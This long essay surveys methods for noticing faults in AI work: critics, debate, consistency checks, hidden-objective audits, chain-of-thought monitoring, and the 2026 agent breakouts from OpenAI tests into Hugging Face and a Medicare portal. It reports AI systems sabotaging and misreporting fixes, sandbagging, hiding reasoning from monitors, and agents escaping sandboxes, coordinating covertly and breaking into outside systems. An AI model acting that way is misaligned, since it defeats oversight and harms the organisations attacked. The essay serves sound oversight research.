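The code experiment used both planted bugs and natural ones that people had already caught. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find, which made the test demanding. But someone had planted or caught every bug in both sets, so the experiment doesn't show how often the critic detects bugs that ChatGPT introduced and nobody has ever recognised. Most of the programs were also short, whereas a real fault may depend on several files. Surveys give a rough indication of what critics miss. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 49.4% of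 respondents in a trial of AI reviewing at a large AI conference thought the AI review had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught.

### Two models argue before a judge

Someone who checks a critic's list of complaints has to settle each one on her own. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models defend different answers to a question and can reply to each other. A person or a weaker model then decides which answer is right.

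Suppose the hospital wants to know whether last year's rota gave every nurse her legal rest. One model claims it did, and the other points to a nurse who had only nine hours between two shifts in May. The first model replies that the nurse asked to swap those shifts and signed a valid waiver. The manager now has to check one waiver instead of a year of shifts. Developers would reward each model for winning, and exposing the other's mistakes would help it win. The proposal relies on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

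Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can often ask it questions. In many trials they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. The judge in consultancy is in a similar position to someone who asks a capable AI to explain its own work and has nobody to challenge the explanation.

Many of the early trials used questions about short stories that the judge had not read. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy, which uses a single adviser, when the debaters could quote from the hidden story. This advantage held for skilled human debaters but not for GPT-4, the leading model of the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results from models, and judges became more accurate when the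 debaters were more persuasive. In consultancy, a more skilled adviser can make judges less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which this happened because judges agreed more often with stronger consultants.

Debate helps less when the judge can read the story too, so some of its advantage came from debaters supplying quotations that the judge could not look up. In 2024, a team led by Zachary Kenton at Google DeepMind tested weaker models as judges on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for the answer directly. This case is more relevant to overseeing highly capable AI, because the overseer can often see all of the system's work and still be unable to judge it.

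*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, tested how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and a stronger system grows. It used four games: debate, the social deception game Mafia, a contest to hide and find malicious code, and a war game. The gap was measured in Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead gives a player about a 91% chance of winning. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate gave the weaker side its best chance of successful oversight at a fixed gap. In all four games, that chance fell as the overseen system became stronger.

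### What people achieve as judges

Two recent trials measured people's accuracy before and after they read AI debates. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The second trial collected 507 human judgments across all its set-ups. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic, which helps explain their low starting scores.

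| Trial | Help the judges had | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| | single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both trials, while a single adviser did not. But 57.6% is not much better than the 50% that participants in the second trial would have scored by guessing between the two statements. An overseer judging an AI's work with that accuracy would make the wrong choice about two times in five.

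Carro and colleagues tried several ways of improving on this. When they combined the judgments of small groups and gave more confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing. Confidence helped predict accuracy. Across the participants who had read debates, judgments made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 27.6% of judgments reached that level.

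How an argument is presented also affects verdicts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a style designed to exploit a known bias, for example by speaking at greater length or using professional jargon. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The researchers used a manipulated debate only if it had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might have been smaller with a random selection.

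People chose correctly 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so some of the gap may reflect which stories were harder. Only 30% of participants could identify the side that used the biased style, and those who could were less likely to choose that side. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Attending to evidence may help, or careful readers may be more likely both to focus on evidence and to choose correctly.

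In both 2026 trials, the judge knew that one of two answers was right and that an opponent would attack the wrong one. An overseer often has a harder task, because she has a single piece of work and doesn't know whether it contains a fault. On the other hand, most participants were members of the public who read one short debate. A trained reviewer with a week and a computer might do better, but the trials don't show by how much.

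### Weaker models as judges

A developer that wants millions of verdicts will probably use a model as the judge, because people are too slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues found that models gained less from debate than people did. Without an induced prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models started with much higher scores than people, so they had less room to improve.

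Elasky and colleagues studied when an AI critic helps a weaker AI judge. They tested five pairs of models on programming contest problems and abstract puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model produced an answer, and a critic of the same strength could agree or disagree with it. In three pairs, the critic made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong answers. The share of wrong answers those judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct ones as before. Further rounds of argument after the first critique brought no measurable improvement.

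In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked less for itself once it had a critique to read. It summarised the disagreement when it could have tested the claim. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the tasks all had answers that a computer could check. But a person with a confident assistant is also tempted to skip the check, and if she does, she loses the benefit Leike argued she would get, which is confirming a flaw for herself.

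Training is harder on a judge than a one-off test, because the model being trained can learn which mistakes the judge, whether human or AI, overlooks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge never saw the answer key, which the researchers used only for measurement.

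When the model trained alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to produce wrong answers that the judge would accept. When it also trained as a critic of its own answers, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. The gain from adding the critic was small, but accuracy also did not decline after the peak. This matters more because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

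This worked only after the researchers limited the critic's length. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think players trained this way will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Their limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also stopped critics from explaining complicated flaws.

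### A flaw that nobody can locate

All of these procedures need somebody to find the flaw. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which nobody can. A dishonest debater builds a long argument for a false conclusion. At least one step must be wrong, and the honest debater may know that, but neither debater knows which step.

Suppose, for example, that a dishonest debater claims a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The debater divides the possible divisors into a million ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The honest debater runs a fast test that shows the number is not prime without revealing its factors. It therefore knows that at least one of the million claims is false, but it can't identify which one without making progress on finding the factors. If it has to challenge a single range,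 it will almost certainly pick one where the claim is true. The judge then sees the challenge fail, just as a challenge would if the number were prime.

In this case the judge could run the fast test herself, but no such test exists for an argument that a new AI is safe to release. She will accept false conclusions if she accepts every argument that survives a challenge, but rejecting every argument with too many steps for her to check would also mean rejecting a great deal of sound research. A milder version of the problem may occur in software. McAleese and colleagues noted that a real bug can be spread across many lines and be hard to locate or explain, and they did not test critics on such bugs.

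Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues have tried to design debates with mathematical guarantees. In their 2023 doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater needs only polynomial time, and a dishonest opponent gains nothing from exponentially more computing. Their 2025 prover-estimator debate deals with obfuscated arguments more directly. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover can then dispute one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

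The estimator doesn't have to know where the flaw is. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being true. The prover would have to show that one of these figures is wrong, and it can't, because it doesn't know where the flaw is either. If the judge multiplies the estimates as though the steps were independent, she gets

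$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so she has no reason to accept the conclusion.

But giving every step in the example 100% would have made the conclusion certain, and few judges could say whether a particular step deserves 99% or 100%. The guarantee therefore requires a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences. Nobody knows how much scientific reasoning can take that form. The human trials of 2025 and 2026 used ordinary debates, so they provide no evidence on this question.

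In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that debate can settle some questions in safety research, even when both sides are honest. Most versions of debate assume that the judge can answer the small question left at the end. In safety research, that question might be how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, and experts may disagree about it. They think breaking a problem down is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question how often that is true.

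The judge also has to assess what the parts show together. Ten papers might each report evidence that a new model is safe, which would be strong support if the results were independent. But if all ten rely on the same false assumption, none of the results is reliable. A critic that examines each paper separately might find no error in any of them, even though the overall conclusion is much stronger than the evidence supports.

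## Noticing through the system's own conduct

Critics and debaters look for flaws in a piece of work. An overseer can also watch how the system behaves while it does the work. The hospital's manager can catch the AI in a false report about booked leave just by reading the access log. She can recognise an ignored instruction by comparing her request with what the AI did, and a contradiction from two of its answers alone.

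### One lie needs another

In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong doubted that a list of forbidden behaviours could keep an AI from manipulating people. He imagined a valet who brings the family albums to an ageing billionaire writing his will. The valet can favour one grandnephew just by putting flattering photographs of him on top. Developers could train an AI not to trick or threaten its user, but Armstrong thought this would be pointless if the AI could lead the user to the same decision through an hour of pleasant conversation.

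In a comment under the post, Paul Christiano replied that he would not want an AI to change his values without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation, so he would ask it what it was trying to achieve. If it admitted that it wanted him to believe something, he would tell it to stop. To continue, it would have to lie or ignore the instruction, and Christiano considers either a more brazen failure than the original steering. He would then ask related questions. A false answer is likely to conflict with something else the AI says, unless the AI tells more lies to keep its answers consistent. He concluded that a series of such tests could show either that the AI is behaving corrigibly or that it is working hard to deceive him, with no unclear cases in between.

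Christiano offered this as a step towards a definition of corrigibility and said it didn't perfectly capture his intuition. It doesn't fully explain how people would notice deception. Each step takes the AI further from its instructions, but the overseer doesn't necessarily see more of what it is doing. If the lies are good enough, she hears the same answers an honest system would give.

Asking more questions gives the manager more chances to notice a problem, just as having more nurses gives her more chances to notice a faulty rota. But each question probably adds less than the last, because a system that has answered nine questions consistently can probably do the same with a tenth. She learns more from questions whose answers she can compare with something the AI doesn't control, such as the wards' own attendance sheets.

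The argument is more convincing as a reason to expect elaborate lies to be rare. A system that has learned to answer honestly in most situations could sustain a deception only by giving many false answers that all support it, and an accidental flaw in training seems unlikely to cause that. But this doesn't help the overseer with the deceptions that do occur.

The argument also assumes that the system knows it is misleading someone and has to lie to continue. Armstrong replied that it is trivial to mislead people with truthful answers. An AI in the valet's position could truthfully say, if asked what it was trying to achieve, that it was helping the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities.

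Finally, someone has to question the AI. A manager who can ask about only a few of its decisions will pick the ones that already look odd. A program can send the AI far more questions than she can, and select them so that conflicting answers are easy to recognise.

### Contradictions in chess, forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested models on tasks where people can't say what the right answer is. Their method is to ask several questions whose right answers must fit together in a known way, whatever those answers are. For a model $f$ and questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a consistency check has the form

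$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

where $P$ is a relation between the questions and $Q$ is the relation that the answers must then satisfy. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check does not show which. The two answers together are a witness that anyone can confirm.

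Fluri and colleagues first tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Leela scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When a board has no pawns and no castling is possible, rotating or mirroring it makes no difference to the game, so the score should stay the same. Doing so changed the score by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 randomly generated positions of this kind. The score should also stay the same when a player makes the only legal move, but it changed that much in 0.05% of 400,000 such positions from a database of games.

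In one position from a master-level game, the chess engine Leela recommended a rook move for Black. After that move, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to zero. Even without knowing what Black should have played, a novice can see that one of those estimates must be badly wrong. Contradictions this large were rare, but a program that searched for them found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

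Language models contradicted themselves far more often when they forecast events. Fluri and colleagues scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| What the forecasts should satisfy | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| A reworded question gets the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
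| A sports record or running total moves only in the direction it can | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

One check tests whether a model's probability estimates satisfy Bayes' rule, which requires that $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$ for any two events. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on the simple checks but only slightly better on this one. Harder checks may therefore still reveal faults in models that pass the simple ones.

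In the legal tests, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using real criminal records. Fluri and colleagues then made some of the records worse, for instance by adding earlier crimes. In 78 cases, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on the worse one. People disagree about who should get bail, but hardly anyone would defend that pattern.

### Errors that agree with each other

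These tests do not show what share of a model's errors the checks reveal, because nobody knew the right answers. A little algebra shows which errors they must miss. Suppose the right probability for an event is $t$, and the model gives $p$ for the event and $q$ for its opposite. Its errors are $e_1 = p - t$ and $e_2 = q - (1 - t)$, so

$$p + q - 1 = e_1 + e_2$$

The check measures only the sum of the errors. If the right probability is 50% and the model gives 90% for the event and 10% for its opposite, each forecast is off by 40 points, but the two errors cancel and the model passes. Similarly, Leela would pass the rotation check if it gave a position the same wrong evaluation in every rotation.

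Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, examined a simpler kind of consistency, using science and trivia questions with known answers. Whenever a language model got a question wrong, they asked it the same question 15 more times. Some errors varied between attempts, while others had the same meaning every time. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors than small models did, but about as many of the repeated ones, or slightly more. On these questions, repeated asking can therefore expose a smaller share of errors as models improve.

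A detector that looks for disagreement among a model's answers did well on the varying errors. Given one wrong answer and one right one, it rated the wrong one more suspicious 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. On the repeated errors, it did so only 36% to 54% of the time, which is about chance. Asking a second model helps, because different models tend to repeat different errors. When one model kept making the same mistake on a question, a larger model from another developer also made it consistently in only 9.6% of cases. That is encouraging for trivia, but two models that learned the same mistaken theory from the same textbooks would still agree.

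Later work on forecasting supports a cautious use of these checks. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) scores contradictions by the profit that a bettor could guarantee from them. For example, if a model gives both main parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone can bet against both forecasts and make money whatever happens. The paper compares these scores with accuracy on questions that resolved in summer 2024.

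More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. For one check on conditional probabilities, the correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. For the check on an event and its opposite, the figures were 0.60 and −0.36, so passing it was no sign of accuracy on the news questions. Some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, its accuracy did not reliably improve. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything would pass several of the checks but be useless. The absence of contradictions is therefore weak evidence that the work is good, even though a contradiction is strong evidence of a fault.

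### Looking for a hidden aim

Contradictions usually have innocent causes, as the one over Leela's rook move presumably did. An overseer may worry more that a system has a hidden aim. To test whether inspection would reveal one, researchers train a model to have such an aim and ask people who don't know the aim to investigate the model.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how developers score answers and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden aim.

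People who know the answer can't repeat the exercise, so Marks's employer, the AI developer Anthropic, later gave it to AI agents. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools that examine its internal activity. A single agent found the aim in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it became fixed on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, they succeeded in 42%. The training data and the tools for examining internal activity were key to these successes, and an outside overseer might have neither. Anthropic had used the exercise to develop the agents, which may have raised the scores.

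*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours that it would rarely admit to. An AI investigator knew there was something to find and could submit ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best additional tool. On the hardest group of models to audit, its success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools.

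The investigator found behaviours that appeared in ordinary answers, such as flattery, just by talking to the model. It had more trouble with a model that gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. To notice this, someone has to think of claiming to work at Anthropic. One tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model produced users who said they worked there. The investigator followed up this clue and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 15 of 16 on another.

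Even with good evidence, the investigator often drew the wrong conclusion. For example, it read summaries of conversations in which a model grew steadily more enthusiastic, which was the planted behaviour, and concluded that the model was telling users what they wanted to hear. Sheshadri and colleagues write that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one. The same is true of bugs in code. A fault of conduct is therefore easy to recognise once somebody suspects it, but an overseer may never suspect it.

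Auditors did better when the misconduct was blatant. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before it releases a model. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and included two harmless models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of the models at work. One experienced auditor had two hours to examine the results and classified all five models correctly.

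In one transcript, a user asks a model to repair a crashing program that scans other AI systems' output for signs of deception. The model deletes the program's lists of warning signs and reports that the program is fixed. A reader who could not have repaired the program can still see that this is sabotage, or at least a false report.

The automated agent's overall report picked out only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries into one assessment. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A company that runs millions of AI tasks could similarly miss a correct alarm because nobody reads it.

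Results were much worse in Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly at first and two of five with better tools, and they wrongly flagged harmless models.

These exercises cannot give a general detection rate for hidden aims, because the auditors knew they were looking for something and had been told to look at a small number of models. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own.

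### Reading the written reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers call this text the chain of thought, and a person or another model can read it while the system is still working. It can reveal a motive behind conduct that looks correct.

In a simulated scenario from the audit by Treutlein and colleagues, an employee orders a model to release another AI system outside the company and cites an emergency authority. The model looks up the authority, finds that it doesn't exist and refuses. Someone who saw only these actions would be pleased, but the model writes in its reasoning that its hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic, and that refusing might win it trust and more freedom to do so later.

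Reading a model's reasoning is a practical tool for developers. OpenAI has said that it helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile". It works only if a misbehaving model writes something that reveals the misbehaviour. OpenAI calls the extent to which this happens monitorability.

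On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to avoid detection, monitors did not detect that it was deliberately underperforming on tests, and they sometimes missed sabotage that OpenAI had asked it to carry out.

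OpenAI stresses that most of its evidence comes from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. It has seen no sign that the model hides its reasoning in innocent-looking text, which suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. However, the model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that monitorability also declined in OpenAI's standard tests. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial".

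OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. How reassuring this is depends on the detection rate for each model, because

$$\text{share of tasks flagged correctly} = \text{share with misbehaviour} \times \text{detection rate}$$

A developer that wants to compare two models by their flags has to know what share of each model's misbehaviour its monitors catch. To use invented figures, if monitors caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would be flagged half as often even if it misbehaved just as much. However, OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra is more likely to respect its limits.

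Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which the model passes information through the same internal layers several times. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes several outside AI safety experts as alarmed by this choice. They mainly feared that other companies would adopt the design and take it further, until people could not read a model's reasoning steps at all. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

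### Honest and mistaken

Wei Dai, another participant in the 2018 discussion, described an AI that would pass all of Christiano's questions. It openly tells its user that it thinks he should reconsider one of his values and offers to present the main arguments for and against. The AI is sincere, but its understanding of moral philosophy is skewed, so it gives some kinds of argument too much weight. It also tries to make the arguments easy to understand, which happens to make them very persuasive. However long the user questions it, he can receive honest answers, notice nothing wrong and come away convinced of something false. Wei Dai thought the same could happen with a belief about facts or with a strategy.

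Christiano accepted that an AI that helps people answer a moral question in a hurry may lead them to the wrong answer, just as they might reach it by themselves. He wanted an AI that tries to help people in the way they want to be helped, and he did not expect it to prevent every error. Such an AI could at least be careful about irreversible commitments.

The honest planner that exhausts the hospital's nurses is mistaken in this way. It has no secret aim for an auditor to discover. A consistency check also finds nothing, because the planner gives the same wrong answer about late and early shifts however the manager words the question. Such checks can catch a sincere mistake only when it varies from one question to another, as Leela's did.

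The system's written reasoning may contain a false assumption, for instance that eleven hours between shifts is enough rest. A fatigue specialist might question that line, but she would be judging the work, using knowledge the manager doesn't have. To the manager, it reads like any other sensible step. The evidence against the assumption is in the wards' sickness records and resignation letters.

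## Noticing through consequences

The hospital's manager can't find the false assumption in the planner's reasoning, but she may still notice its effects on her staff. People learn of many faults this way, without knowing how the work was done or whether the worker was honest. For an overseer to learn of a fault from its consequences, five things have to happen: the AI's act has an effect, the effect leaves a sign, someone sees the sign, someone traces it to the AI, and the people responsible for the AI learn of it.

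If any of these steps fails, the fault stays silent. Write $p_1$ to $p_5$ for the chance that each step happens once the earlier ones have, and $t_1$ to $t_5$ for the time each one takes. Then

$$\text{detection rate} = p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4 p_5 \qquad\qquad \text{detection lag} = t_1 + t_2 + t_3 + t_4 + t_5$$

If every step succeeds 90% of the time, the overseer learns of only 59% of faults.

### From the act to the people responsible

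An act can be wrong long before it has any effect. The rota planner might have a mistake that does no damage until an infection closes a ward, just as some faults in code surface only after years. An agent, meaning an AI that carries out a task over many steps by itself, might copy a password it has no right to and never use it.

An effect doesn't always leave a sign. A nurse who has worked a late shift and then an early one may be slow to notice that a patient is getting worse. The patient's notes show that he got worse, but this sometimes happens to patients anyway, and nothing in the notes shows that a rested nurse would have noticed an hour sooner.

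A sign that something is wrong helps only if somebody looks at it. The hospital may keep its sickness figures in a monthly table sorted by ward, when the pattern would appear only if someone sorted them by shift. Wentworth thinks buyers overlook faults all the time. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he writes that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, he would usually find faults he hadn't noticed that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to remove. Someone replied that learning more about popular products mostly reveals good design they had been unaware of. Somebody would have to research many products in depth to settle this.

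People can also see the sign but fail to trace it to its cause. Everyone at the hospital knows that nurses are resigning, but nobody connects this with the rota.

Finally, whoever notices the problem has to report it. Suppose a ward sister works out that the shift pattern is exhausting her team, and starts swapping shifts by hand. She has solved her own problem, so she may never mention it to the manager. The developer, which may have sold the same planner to fifty hospitals, is even less likely to hear of it.

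### What the delay costs

If a fault does harm at a steady rate $h$ and the detection lag is $L$, the harm done before anyone responsible knows is

$$H = h \times L$$

Suppose one fault makes the planner book £2,000 of needless overtime a week, and staff notice after 200 weeks. Another fault makes it cancel operations at a cost of £50,000 an hour, and staff notice after eight hours. Each fault has cost the hospital £400,000 by the time staff notice it. The harm continues until somebody fixes the fault, so the total cost also depends on how long staff take to respond.

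Delay is more harmful if the rate of harm is growing. If the rate doubles every day, about as much damage happens on the last day as on all the earlier days together, so learning of the fault one day sooner roughly halves the total.

Some harm comes all at once, however, and faster detection does nothing to reduce it. If the first act does a fixed amount of harm $F$, the total is

$$H = F + hL$$

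Suppose the AI publishes patients' records. The hospital might take the page down within a minute, but it can't undo the disclosure to anyone who has already read it. Even with no lag, the hospital still bears $F$, because there are no consequences to notice until the harm has begun. Noticing through consequences can therefore protect people only from what follows the first harm. It is useless when the first harm is itself an irreversible disaster. To prevent that, an overseer has to notice something in the AI's conduct beforehand or judge the plan before it goes ahead.

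Someone could reply that small failures usually come before large ones, so the early, minor consequences will give enough warning. Such warnings did come before the best-documented agent incident of 2026, and OpenAI's staff saw several of them.

### Who noticed the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack into software. It ran them as agents, with some safeguards switched off, in a closed environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation organisation METR sent investigators to OpenAI, together with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board, although OpenAI had meant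 to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

A few weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to research public spending on medicines.

The table compares these two break-ins with an incident inside OpenAI in late June, when agents took control of a shared store of software packages. Its last two columns show the number of days from the first act.

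| Incident | First act | Who noticed first, and how | OpenAI knew after | Affected organisation knew after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's software store | 26 June | OpenAI, after the agents' traffic crashed the store | 9 days | 9 days (OpenAI itself) |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, in its own systems | 9 days | 2 days at most |
| Break-in at the Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, while going back over old records | 54 days | 84 days |

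Hugging Face noticed quickly because the attack was large and busy. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. It could tell that an autonomous AI was responsible, but not whose it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the intrusion by the time it made the attack public on 16 July.

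The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its data. It did not yet know that its own agents were the attackers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the discovery began on 19 July, when an alert led staff to investigate an attack by agents on OpenAI's internal systems. They found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company held part of the evidence, and they might have taken longer to put it together if the agents had not also attacked OpenAI's systems.

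The delay mattered less than it might have because Hugging Face had already shut the agents out. But the harm had grown quickly before then. Early on 11 July, a single agent found a way to get data from Hugging Face's servers that it should not have been able to access, and by that afternoon hundreds of agents had joined in. They downloaded four private code repositories. Replacing credentials stopped them from taking more but could not undo those downloads.

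### Warnings that went no further

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to agents in the hacking test, and the people on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the software store crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. Staff took the store offline, made repairs and resumed the tests two days later.

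In these cases the agents' actions had effects that left signs, and people saw the signs and traced them to the agents. The process failed at the last step because, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. On 8 July agents built a new board, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of their work there.

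Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI puts it more mildly, accepting that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Such signals are harder to judge at the time, because a company running tens of thousands of agents at once gets many odd reports, and most presumably come to nothing. But by 5 July the staff had evidence that agents had taken over part of the company's own infrastructure, which seems as strong a warning as they could have expected.

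### The Medicare portal

The break-in at the Medicare portal was much less noticeable. The agent copied unpublished statistics and some internal files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, could search its logs for traces of the agent, but it had no reason to do so until OpenAI told it about the break-in.

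*When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the break-in on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and told the Australian government 30 days later. Documents the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, show that OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public in the early hours of 10 September. Staff at Services Australia first saw the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of that inbox. On 15 September, almost three months after the break-in, they confirmed the weakness the agent had used, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard about the incident four days later.

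The agency closed the hole about five days after getting the email. OpenAI had taken 83 days to send it, and for most of that time nobody at the company knew there was anything to report.

OpenAI has since tried to shorten both delays. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in unexpected ways. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports his claim that this allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. Such an alarm responds to what the agent does, so it can go off before the victim feels any effect.

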